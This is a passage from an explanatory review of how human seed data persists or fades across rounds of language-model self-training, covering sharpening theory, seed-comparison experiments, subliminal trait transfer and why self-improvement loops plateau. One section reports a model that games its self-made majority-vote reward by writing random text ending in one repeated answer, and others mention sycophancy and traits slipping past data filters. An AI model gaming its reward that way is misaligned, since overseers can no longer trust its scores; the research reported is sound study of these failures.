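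Under their formula for the end state, solutions that reach the majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another, and all other solutions disappear. Stylistic habits that don't affect the final answer therefore persist. For example, if 70 percent of the solutions reaching the majority answer were chatty at the start, 70 percent of them are chatty at the end.

He et al. also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes, using its own average log-probability as the reward. They tracked its answers under *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most likely next word. On 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. Two of the other three went from wrong to right. On those two, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though greedy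 decoding started out wrong, so the model's scores already favoured the correct answer.

These runs began from a pretrained model with no human seed, so they show that a starting preference persists, whatever its source. They also show a limit of the theory, which treats each question separately. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, it began to get two unrelated problems right. The model answers every question with the same weights, so a seed's effect on one subject could spread to others in ways the formula doesn't capture.

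### The reference model as the dividing line

The sharpening formula can produce forgetting as well, if the reference changes. Let the reward still be the current model's log-probability, but let the penalty tie the next model to some other reference, with probability ρ for each answer. The same algebra makes q proportional to ρ × π^β. It is easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

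next log odds = reference's log odds + β × current log odds

The following table compares two runs from different seeds, with β at 0.6 and the gap in log odds scaled to start at 1.

| Reference model | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model, the same in both runs | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| The model first trained on the seed, kept fixed | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
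| The latest model, replaced each round | 1.6 | 10.5 | Grows without limit |

When every round is tied to the pretrained model, the seed's influence decays as it does in iterated learning, with the same half-life of 1.4 rounds. The pretrained model acts as a prior shared by both runs, so its effect cancels when they are compared. A fixed reference that has learned from the seed works like replay because it restores the seed's preference each round. If the latest model replaces the reference, the runs share nothing that could draw them together.

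A shared reference keeps the gap from growing only while β stays below 1. Above that, the model's own preferences outweigh the reference and the gap grows. The table assumes exact updates and unlimited data. Real training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample, so the model would change more slowly and less evenly.

### What the convergence theorem measures

Fu and colleagues proved exponential decay for a loop whose reference is always the latest model, even though a seed's effect should grow in that case. The discrepancy comes from how they measure the initial model.

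Their measure, the *policy condition number* κ, is the average over questions of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives its top answer. A model that gives its top answers a probability of 0.5 has a κ of 2, and a completely certain model has a κ of 1. In the three-answer example, κ falls from 2 to 1.52, then 1.16, then 1.02. It takes exactly the same values for seed A and seed B, although the two runs end with different answers.

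The theorem bounds how often the final model is still unsure of itself. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, the share of questions on which the model's top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the condition number at the start, c is the lowest probability that any top answer has, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Only the last term contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues calculate that it becomes negligible once T reaches the order of

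log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc))

Suppose the initial model is very diffuse, with a κ₀ of one million, each round uses 10,000 pairs, and c is 0.01. The numerator is then log 10,000, or 9.2, and the denominator is log 11, or 2.4, which gives roughly four rounds. Squaring κ₀ to a trillion raises the number of rounds only to about ten.

This calculation gives a meaningful number only if c is a lower bound for just the later rounds, after the model has become more confident. Fu and colleagues define c more strictly, as the minimum over all rounds, including the start. By that definition, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so log(cκ₀) is never above zero and the formula requires no rounds.

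The theorem also assumes a very weak penalty, whose weight β is of order 1/√n in the proof, where n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a β of 0.01, the power in the exact update would be 101, and a single round would raise the probability of answer 1 from 0.5 to almost 1. The extra rounds then mainly make up for errors from limited data.

The effect of the initial model's uncertainty therefore decays, but the proof depends on its preferred answer carrying over. At each step, Fu and colleagues bound how often the new model gives too little probability to the previous model's top answer, then note that the new model's own top answer must be at least as probable. When the bound is tight, the new model is confident because it has kept the old answer. A very diffuse start can make the bound loose, in which case sampling error could still make the model prefer a different answer. That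 would weaken the seed's influence by chance, without improving the answer.

The bound doesn't involve correctness either. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening improves true performance when the answers to which a model assigns high probability also tend to be good, which they express as a covariance between likelihood and quality. If answer 2 is right, the run from seed A gets worse each round, and its chance of being right falls from 30 percent to under 2 percent. Meanwhile, κ improves just as it would if answer 1 were right. A loop could therefore satisfy the theorem without reducing the mistakes it inherited from its seed.

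### Information can fall while its effect grows

The *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, limits what any of these loops can do. If a first quantity affects a third only through a second, the third can't contain more information about the first than the second does. Huang and colleagues use it to argue that self-training can't create knowledge that a model lacks. They see improvement as making existing knowledge easier to reach. The same inequality applies to the seed. If the seed affects each round only through the previous model, then

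I(seed; next model) ≤ I(seed; current model)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a coin toss chooses the seed, so identifying it takes one bit of information. In the terse-or-chatty loop, the fifth model's habit contains only about 0.006 bits of that information, and nothing done to that model later can recover the rest.

Exact sharpening loses no information about the seed, because anyone who knew all the model's probabilities could still tell seed A from seed B. But the seed becomes much easier to detect from the model's answers. At the start, one sampled answer provides about 0.04 bits of information about the seed, and someone guessing the seed from it would be right 60 percent of the time. After three rounds, one answer provides 0.88 bits, and the guess would be right 98 percent of the time. The total information about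 the seed never rises above one bit, even though the seed's effect on what users see becomes much larger.

The inequality no longer holds when later rounds use the seed again. SPIN reuses the dataset's answers every round, and a loop that writes new tasks from seed examples reuses those examples, so information about the seed can rise again after falling. A fixed program that checks answers doesn't have this effect, because it can add a lot of information about which answers are right but none about which seed the loop started from.

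## What happens when the same loop starts from different seeds

The most direct test of seed influence is to run one loop from two different seeds and see whether the models stay different. Hardly anyone has done this over many rounds. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) comes closest, and found that two very different starting texts led to nearly the same result within ten rounds. Other researchers gave a model a noticeable trait, such as a mystical tone or a fondness for owls, and found that the trait was still present after ten or twenty rounds.

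### Natural and artificial text

Guo and colleagues used two pretrained models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two seeds of 50,000 passages each. The natural seed came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The regular seed came from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of about the same size. The grammar had only 12 verb patterns, every past tense ended in *-ed*, and each role in a sentence, such as giver or receiver, always took the same position.

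In each round, the latest model generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on that text, so only the text passed from one round to the next. They ran each condition five times with different random numbers.

To compare the results, the researchers measured *compositional systematicity*, or how regularly a sentence's form follows its meaning. For example, "Anna lent a bike to Tom" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" both describe a giver, an object and a receiver, using the same grammatical pattern. The measure is the correlation, across many pairs of sentences, between how much the two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in form. It is 0 if the two differences are unrelated and 1 if they rank the pairs identically. Ordinary human text scored about 0.43.

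| Round (LLaMA-2) | Natural seed | Regular seed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed itself) | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The five runs from the natural seed ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so the remaining gap is no bigger than the differences between runs that shared a seed. With Mistral, the two seeds gave 0.48 and 0.53 after three rounds, and both gave 0.34 after ten. If the LLaMA-2 gap shrank by a constant proportion each round, it halved about every four rounds, though the published figures are rounded, so the halving time could be anywhere from about three to six rounds.

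That is faster than the simplest theory predicts. In the terse-or-chatty chain, passing on a hundred answers a round was enough to make forgetting extremely slow, and this loop passed on 50,000 passages. The likely reason is that real models copy imperfectly even with plenty of data. Three passes of fine-tuning reproduce a text's patterns only roughly, and the sampling settings exclude the least likely words every time. These distortions push both runs in similar directions, however much text each round contains.

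The two runs became similar before either had leveled off. With the natural seed, systematicity was still falling, from 0.38 at round 7 to 0.31 at round 10. Guo and colleagues give two estimates of when the loop would level off, 17 rounds and 25 to 30 rounds. So 0.31 and 0.33 are better read as points on a shared decline than as final values.

### What disappears first

Guo and colleagues also tracked 50 English constructions in the runs from the natural seed. They counted a construction as surviving while its entropy, a measure of variety, stayed above half its value in the seed.

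| Kind of construction | Examples | Average last round |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | Rhetorical questions; "No," said Mary | 3.1 |
| Pragmatic | It was Mary who left | 4.2 |
| Morphological | Passives and comparatives | 6.1 |
| Basic syntax | Mary saw John; Mary is tall | 8.7 |

Rare constructions tended to disappear first, as theory predicts. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32 percent of its original variety after ten rounds, and the most common quarter kept 88 percent. The correlation between a construction's log frequency and its survival was 0.73, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation in survival. If a seed were chosen for its rhetorical questions, that trait would probably disappear from the model's output within a few rounds, while a preference between two common sentence patterns could last much longer.

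Irregular verbs changed in the same way. The models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third round, but they kept writing "went" until the tenth. "Went" must have appeared countless times in LLaMA-2's pretraining data, so the change to "goed" is not simply a return to what the model learned in pretraining. The training loop itself seems to push models toward a particular end state.

The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, affected systematicity more than the seed did. At temperatures of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, systematicity after ten rounds was 0.24, 0.31 and 0.37. Changing the temperature therefore moved the result by up to 0.13, while changing the entire seed moved it by 0.02. Systematicity also peaked earlier at lower temperatures, in round 2 instead of round 4. Cutting the sample to 5,000 passages similarly moved the peak from round 3 to round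 1 or 2, and the loop levelled off by round 15.

### A filter that keeps quality up

In the unfiltered loop, the text got worse as the seed's influence faded. A second experiment helps separate these two changes. Guo and colleagues kept only 70 percent of the passages each round, chosen either at random or by quality. For the quality filter, a larger model scored each passage on how well a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether it could be summarised faithfully.

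Random filtering made almost no difference, and systematicity ended at 0.33. Quality filtering kept it at 0.48, or 0.47 with an evaluator from a different model family. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a language passed between learners keeps its structure only if they also have to use it to communicate.

The filtered runs all started from the natural seed, which scored 0.41, and their text ended up more systematic than the seed, at 0.48. The filter must therefore have added a standard of its own rather than merely preserving the seed's. A run from the regular seed might also have ended near 0.48, in which case the loop would have kept its quality but lost the seed's influence. This is a guess, because no filtered run started from the regular seed.

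### How far the result reaches

This loop is quite different from self-instruction or self-rewarding. The models continued passages of ordinary text instead of answering requests, and no judge trained on human rankings was involved. Training also restarted from the pretrained model, so the seed's influence could not carry over through the weights. The short prompts matter too, because giving both runs the same prompts would help make them more similar, while taking prompts from each run's own seed would help keep them different.

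The comparison between seeds also relies on a single measure, systematicity. Two models can score 0.31 and 0.33 and still write about different subjects or in different tones. Guo and colleagues report that the overall distributions of their runs grew more alike, with a measure of the distance between them falling from 0.042 to 0.019. But those runs used the same starting data and differed in their random numbers, so the result doesn't show whether models that start from different data also grow more alike.

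### Chains of people and chains of prompts

Guo and colleagues designed the regular-seed test with the human function-learning experiment mentioned earlier in mind. In that experiment, 288 students learned to predict the height of one bar from the length of another. The students formed 32 chains of nine, and each student's test answers became the next student's training examples. The first student in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs, with eight chains for each.

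After nine people, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line and three on a falling line. Two of those three were among the eight chains that began with a falling line, and the third began with random pairs. None of the eight chains that began with a rising line ended with a falling one. These numbers are tiny, but people seem to lean towards falling lines too, if less strongly than towards rising ones. A seed that matches even a minor leaning may last longer than one that matches none.

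Zhu and Griffiths ran a version with coin flips alongside their lifespan chains. They gave GPT-4 the results of ten flips, had it estimate how often the coin would land heads in another hundred, and drew ten new flips at that rate for the next prompt. The chains started at 30, 50 or 70 percent heads, but after 12 rounds most of the estimates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

A two-humped pattern like this can appear even when the starting point still matters. Suppose a model had no leaning of its own and simply repeated the proportion it saw. Every chain would eventually get stuck at all heads or all tails by chance, but a chain that started at 70 percent heads would end at all heads 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one that started at 30. Pooling the chains would produce the same two humps and hide this permanent 40-point gap. GPT-4 surely does have leanings, and Zhu and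 Griffiths wanted to know its overall expectations, so pooling made sense for them. Finding the seed's influence would require sorting the final answers by where each chain began.

### Traits that restarting does not erase

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, started the same kind of loop from seeds with seven different traits. These included "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, and "lucky", a superstitious optimism. Language models wrote the seed examples. Each trained model answered questions about personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

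When every round restarted from the initial model and used SFT, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Passing on 250 or 1,000 answers a round kept bliss roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Restarting evidently doesn't erase a seed trait if it keeps appearing in the generated text. Bliss probably outlasted the difference between Guo and colleagues' two texts because it appears in almost every answer and is a natural response to questions about personal troubles. Systematicity, by contrast, is a faint statistical property that a model can get slightly wrong in every sentence.

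Very small samples gave erratic results. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers a round, the lucky trait grew stronger, but with 26 seed examples it dropped almost to zero by the sixth round. Repeat runs suggest that this difference came from chance rather than from the two extra examples. Roe and colleagues repeated four of the cases in which a trait had grown, using the same seed-trained model and new random numbers. The lucky trait grew again in none of ten attempts, and sycophancy in five of ten.

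Roe and colleagues ran a DPO loop that always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the initial model's. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the lucky and bliss traits usually held or grew, and in some runs they reached an extreme. Restarting from the initial model each round mostly stopped this. A trait grew in only one restarted setting, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round.

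This is the best evidence so far that a seed's influence can grow through the weights, as theory suggests it might. However, the DPO loop itself pushed toward the seeded trait, because it rewarded whatever set the new model apart from the initial one, which was mainly that trait. A judge that ignored luck would not apply the same pressure, and one that penalized it could reverse the effect.

### Values after preference training

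Self-rewarding loops typically start with SFT and continue with preference training, so a seed's values last only if preference training doesn't change them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They measured a model's values by its stance on 550 contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

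They also varied the SFT data, using WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which came from the Self-Instruct method. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised support by 15. The datasets lean the same way. Of the examples that touched on the contested topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions. Most of the shift towards neutrality came in the first tenth of training.

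Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training, using two popular datasets, and concluded that it changed the models' values little or not at all. That conclusion seems fair for DPO, where the largest shift on the three topics they tabulate was 13 points. The conclusion is too strong for SimPO, a related method without a reference model, which raised support for climate action by 27 points.

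They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or wording. As with the courteous opening sentence described earlier, DPO does little to change what both answers share. To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against the value in question. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also penalises departures from the SFT model, still barely changed it.

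In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so they may differ even less in stance than the answers in a public dataset. If so, the seed's values could outlast its style, because the pairs still differ in style. This is an extrapolation, since Bhatia and colleagues put each model through SFT and preference training only once, and nobody appears to have tracked such values through several generations of self-training.

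Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides evidence for the same conclusion in much larger models. The researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets scored similarly on refusing harmless requests, cheating at a programming task and choosing badly in dilemmas. The comparison used only one SFT mixture, so pretraining could explain part of the similarity, and the researchers don't claim that the result holds for other model families.

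A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, found that removing the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to keep the trait out of the model. Deleting the obvious examples might therefore not be enough to replace part of a seed.

### Traits in unrelated data

*Subliminal learning* is one way a trait can get past a filter. In the original experiments, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, a teacher model with a trait, such as a strong preference for cats, continued lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except the numbers. A student model trained on the remaining numbers then tended to name the cat as its favourite animal. The trait transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones.

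Those experiments covered one step from teacher to student. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) listed whether a trait survives several steps as a question worth investigating. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this the following month in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples, and had each copy write 30,000 number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the sequences that passed the filter, had it write its own, and continued this way for ten rounds. Only the first model in each chain had the word "owl" in its training data.

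The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. After one round of training on numbers, the rate was 55.6 percent, and after ten it was 21.1 percent, averaged over three chains. The untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the remaining mentions came from the seed. The decay slowed, with a half-life of between four and five rounds at first and nearly ten later. The rate after each round was about 86 percent of the previous one up to round 5, and about 93 percent after that.

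Vo and colleagues also measured how the owl training had shifted the first models' internal activations, and how much of that shift each later model reproduced. At round 10, the models still reproduced about 57 percent of it in one of the later layers. That share was falling so slowly that, if the trend continued, 45 percent would be left after a hundred rounds.

These figures probably overstate how well a typical trait survives. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter. For two of the eight owl-trained models they tested, the filter removed about 98 percent of the sequences because the models kept writing words instead of numbers. A chain that began with such a model had too little data left to pass the trait on.

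The effect also depends heavily on how the models are trained. Vo and colleagues used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaks at an intermediate rank and disappears when all the weights are trained. A loop that trains the whole model may therefore avoid this kind of transfer, at least when the data consist of numbers.

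Nief and colleagues also found that the trait shows up mainly when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, is the same in testing as in training. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the matching prompt and 12.9 percent with an empty one, against 8.9 percent for the untrained model. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls when the system prompt was empty, but part of the internal shift remained. When the researchers added that shift to the activations of the untrained base model, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers, even with the empty prompt. Two runs whose text looks identical in one setting could therefore still differ because of their seeds.

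## Why performance stops improving after a few iterations

Several of the traits described above lasted for ten or twenty rounds of training, but test scores often stop rising much sooner. The evidence mostly suggests that loops stall for reasons other than using up their human seed data.

### Where "two or three iterations" comes from

The figure of "a few iterations" partly reflects how long researchers choose to run their experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on self-rewarding typically ran for two or three iterations. Yuan and colleagues, for example, stopped after two rounds of self-training. The win rate had just risen by 5.1 points, nearly as much as the 5.4 points of the round before, so those results show no sign of a ceiling. The project page for *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a seedless self-play system, also reports gains after three iterations.

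Wang, Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge on all three tests.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard score | MT-Bench score out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.73 | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 19.92 | 8.8 | 5.66 |

The win rate gained 8.3 points in the first two rounds and 2.9 in the last two. It barely rose in round 3, then rose 2.4 points in round 4. The other two scores rose in round 3 and fell slightly in round 4, although the drop on Arena-Hard was well within its margin of error. Someone who stopped after three rounds could have reported a plateau based on the win rate, or steady progress based on the other two scores.

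Wang, He and colleagues (2024) also found, in *CREAM*, that the improvement from self-rewarding can diminish after several iterations in models of around 7 billion parameters. Wu, Li and Liu (2024) saw gains level off after four or five rounds. These results don't establish two or three iterations as a general limit.

### Fifteen rounds of self-play

R-Zero is a useful test because people supply no example questions or answers. It makes two copies of one pretrained model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

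reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing near-copies of other questions in the same batch. With eight answers, a question earns 1 if four agree, 0.5 if six agree and nothing if all eight agree. The reward therefore favours questions that the Solver finds hard but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on questions in this middle range, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the majority.

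Huang, Yu and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. To find out what happens later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero and five other loops for 15 rounds, each starting from that model. Three of the others were Absolute Zero, SPIN and a plain loop with no selection or reward shaping. The remaining two were STaR, which trains a model on a filtered selection of its own solutions, and R-Diverse, a self-play system designed to keep the questions varied.

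| Loop | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy in round 15 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 4 | 42.99% | 28.93% | 14.1 |
| STaR | 9 | 45.43% | 36.37% | 9.1 |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.55% | 37.41% | 10.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.27% | 41.58% | 6.7 |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.74% | 44.32% | 4.4 |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.91% | 45.47% | 4.4 |

The paper's main text identifies the run that peaked in round 4 as R-Zero, but its appendices identify it as the plain loop, which checked answers against known correct ones. R-Zero peaked in round 9. The main text also dates the plain loop's decline to round 9, although the loop's accuracy had already fallen to 38.28 percent by round 8.

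Performance rose, levelled off and then fell in all six loops. The plain loop followed the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, peaking in round 5, and on a programming task, peaking in round 6. The timing of the peak is much less consistent than the pattern. Chu and colleagues saw R-Zero peak in its second round, so the same method can peak early or late depending on how people run it.

### A measure of what is new in each round

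Wang, Li and colleagues wanted a warning that a loop was about to decline. They proposed *learnable information gain*, which measures how much the text of one round differs from the text of the round before. They take a small language model, Pythia-160M, and train it for one pass on the previous round's questions and answers. They then measure how hard it is for the small model to predict each round's text, using the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The gain is

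C = average for the new round − average for the previous round

Suppose every text is about either algebra or geometry, the previous round was 80 percent algebra, and the small model has learned exactly those proportions. Its loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, on an algebra text and −log 0.2, or 1.61, on a geometry text. Its average loss on the previous round is 0.50. If the new round is half algebra and half geometry, the average is 0.92, so C is 0.92 − 0.50, or 0.42. If the mix stays the same, C is 0. If algebra rises to 95 percent of the new round, C falls to −0.21.

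When the small model fits the previous round perfectly, C equals the change in entropy between the two rounds plus their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. These two terms can cancel, so C is always 0 when the rounds are identical but can also be 0 when they differ. For example, if the previous round was half algebra and half geometry, every text has a loss of 0.69, and C stays at 0 even if the next round drops geometry altogether.

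In the plain loop, C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang, Li and colleagues also tracked four common warning signals: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's predictions, the share of distinct word sequences in its output, and how little its outputs overlap. All four fluctuated without indicating the decline.

In all six loops, C fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping each loop once C had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.32 percent, compared with 39.01 percent at round 15 and 47.15 percent at each loop's best round. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop gave 47.01 percent, but this requires problems with known answers. Five of the six loops peaked between rounds 7 and 9, so always stopping at round 8 might have done nearly as well on those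 five, but Wang, Li and colleagues did not compare their method with such a rule.

One explanation for the fall in performance is that the loop keeps training after it has stopped producing anything new. If a model trained on a fair sample of its own text, the updates would cancel out on average and the model would stay much the same. But these loops exclude unlikely words when they sample and then filter the answers, so each round shifts probability towards answers that were already common. Between rounds 4 and 15, the plain loop's chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent. The average number of different correct solutions it found for each problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

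C compares each round with the previous one, not with the seed, so a C of zero means only that a run has stopped changing. Two runs that started from different seeds could both reach zero and still differ as their seeds did, with one giving chatty answers and the other terse ones.

### Preferred and rejected answers grow alike

Self-rewarding loops may stop improving because the preferred and rejected answers in their preference pairs become too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score both kinds of answer in each round. Over four rounds, the gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the trained model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

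The form of the DPO loss explains why this could slow training down. The update for each pair is proportional to

(1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

Here r measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer w over the rejected answer l than the reference model does. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, their directions nearly cancel and the model hardly changes, whatever the value of the first factor. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the directions is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers.

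Tiny updates would explain a plateau better than a decline, because they barely change the model. A model whose training stalled for this reason would keep whatever it had learned from its seed data up to that point.

The evidence for this explanation is decent but incomplete. The win rate still rose by 2.4 points in round 4, when the gap between the answers had almost closed. Wang, Wang and colleagues also widened the gap by taking rejected answers from the initial, seed-trained model. This raised the final win rate, but the gains on this test still eventually shrank, with increases of 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points over four rounds. On Arena-Hard, the same model still gained 2 points in the last round.

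### When the model judges no better than it writes

Self-training works only if the training loop can select answers that are better than the model's usual ones. One simple method is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60 percent of the time. The majority of five attempts will be right 68 percent of the time, so training towards the majority should help. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time, and training towards it makes the model worse. Once the model gives the same answer on every attempt, the vote is no better than a single answer, so training on it brings no further improvement.

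In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes of this kind. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with the majority and 0 otherwise. Training weighted each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 24 of the 32 agree, the average is 0.75, so each majority answer has a weight of 0.25 and each of the others −0.75. If all 32 agree, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

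On a set of just 30 competition problems, accuracy soon levelled off and stayed there, and the model eventually settled on a single answer for nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that training stopped having any effect once the votes were unanimous.

The results were different on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as quickly as it did when the model trained on the correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting accuracy, and then fell sharply, while training on the correct answers kept improving accuracy slowly. Each step counts as a round in the sense used here, because it includes generating answers, voting on them and updating the model. The model therefore improved for hundreds of rounds, although each one was far smaller than a round of self-rewarding.

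### Wrong labels that build up

When accuracy on DAPO collapsed, the model's reward from its own votes suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues found that the model was writing essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns a perfect reward because all 32 answers to a question agree. With a steady supply of new problems, some disagreement always remains, and the model can remove it more easily by giving one answer to everything than by learning to solve the problems.

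*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof, similar to the one by He, Zuo and colleagues, that training on votes makes the model certain of its most likely answer even if that answer is wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse under majority voting, in which the model repeats a wrong final answer but its reasoning stays mostly orderly. Performance on coding and general-knowledge tests was similar before and after the collapse. So a collapse in mathematics need not erase what a model has learned in other areas, including anything it learned from a seed.

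How soon such loops fail depends a good deal on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the tested models, a small one specialised in mathematics, remained stable under prolonged training with self-made rewards. It was stable when it trained on majority votes, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training on DAPO by having the starting model vote once on every problem, then training on those answers as permanent labels. Performance was comparable to that of the original method. The fixed labels contained mistakes too, but they couldn't multiply as the model changed. Similarly, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found that freezing a faulty judge kept its errors from growing. Restricting training to the easiest third of the problems also helped, and accuracy kept improving through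 three passes over them.

In self-rewarding loops, wrong labels can come from forced choices. If two answers are equally good, the judge must still prefer one of them, and the next model learns this arbitrary preference and then acts as the judge itself. Wang, He and colleagues suspect that such errors accumulate and that this is why the gains of smaller models fade. Their remedy is to rank the answers with both the current model and the previous one, and to trust the preference less when the rankings disagree. If the agreement rate is 0.8, the loss for a pair becomes

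0.8 × (DPO loss with A preferred) + 0.2 × (DPO loss with B preferred)

Ordinary DPO on this pair can always reduce its loss by favouring A more strongly. The mixed loss is lowest when σ of the margin between the answers equals 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At that point, training stops widening the margin. But the two judges used in this check are consecutive versions of one model, so a bias that both inherited from the seed data would make them agree and would probably go undetected.

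Researchers haven't settled how these explanations fit together. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unresolved.

### A loop that improved for over 250 steps

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a loop that did not stall early. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, acts as a proposer that writes questions, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores both. The proposer's reward depends equally on the quality of a question, its difficulty for the solver and its formatting. Questions with a quality score below 0.7 out of 1 don't enter the solver's training pool.

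Chen, Wang and colleagues' models improved for over 250 steps. They contrast this with R-Zero, whose three reported iterations contained 45 steps for the solver and 15 for the challenger, with the same batch size. 250 steps is more than five times R-Zero's 45 solver steps, though the difference is smaller than a comparison of 250 steps with three iterations would suggest. They don't identify when their own loop stops improving, so it may simply stall later.

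The filter on questions seems to matter. Without it, the final average over 22 benchmarks dropped from 59.87 to 56.15, because poor questions entered the pool and then served as examples for new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pu and colleagues, which found that controlling which generated tasks enter training does more for stability than reward design.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried two sets of starting questions, which allows a rough comparison of seeds. One set had 16 questions that the model had written itself, and the other had 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers. When the proposer based about half of its new questions on ones from the pool, the final average was 58.51 with the smaller set and 59.87 with the larger. Changing how the proposer used the larger set made a bigger difference. The average was 57.11 when it based every new question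 on one from the pool and 58.18 when it based none on them. Final scores in this loop therefore depended at least as much on how it used its starting questions as on which ones it had. The scores can't show whether the two sets led to different subjects or styles.

### Whether losing the seed is the cause

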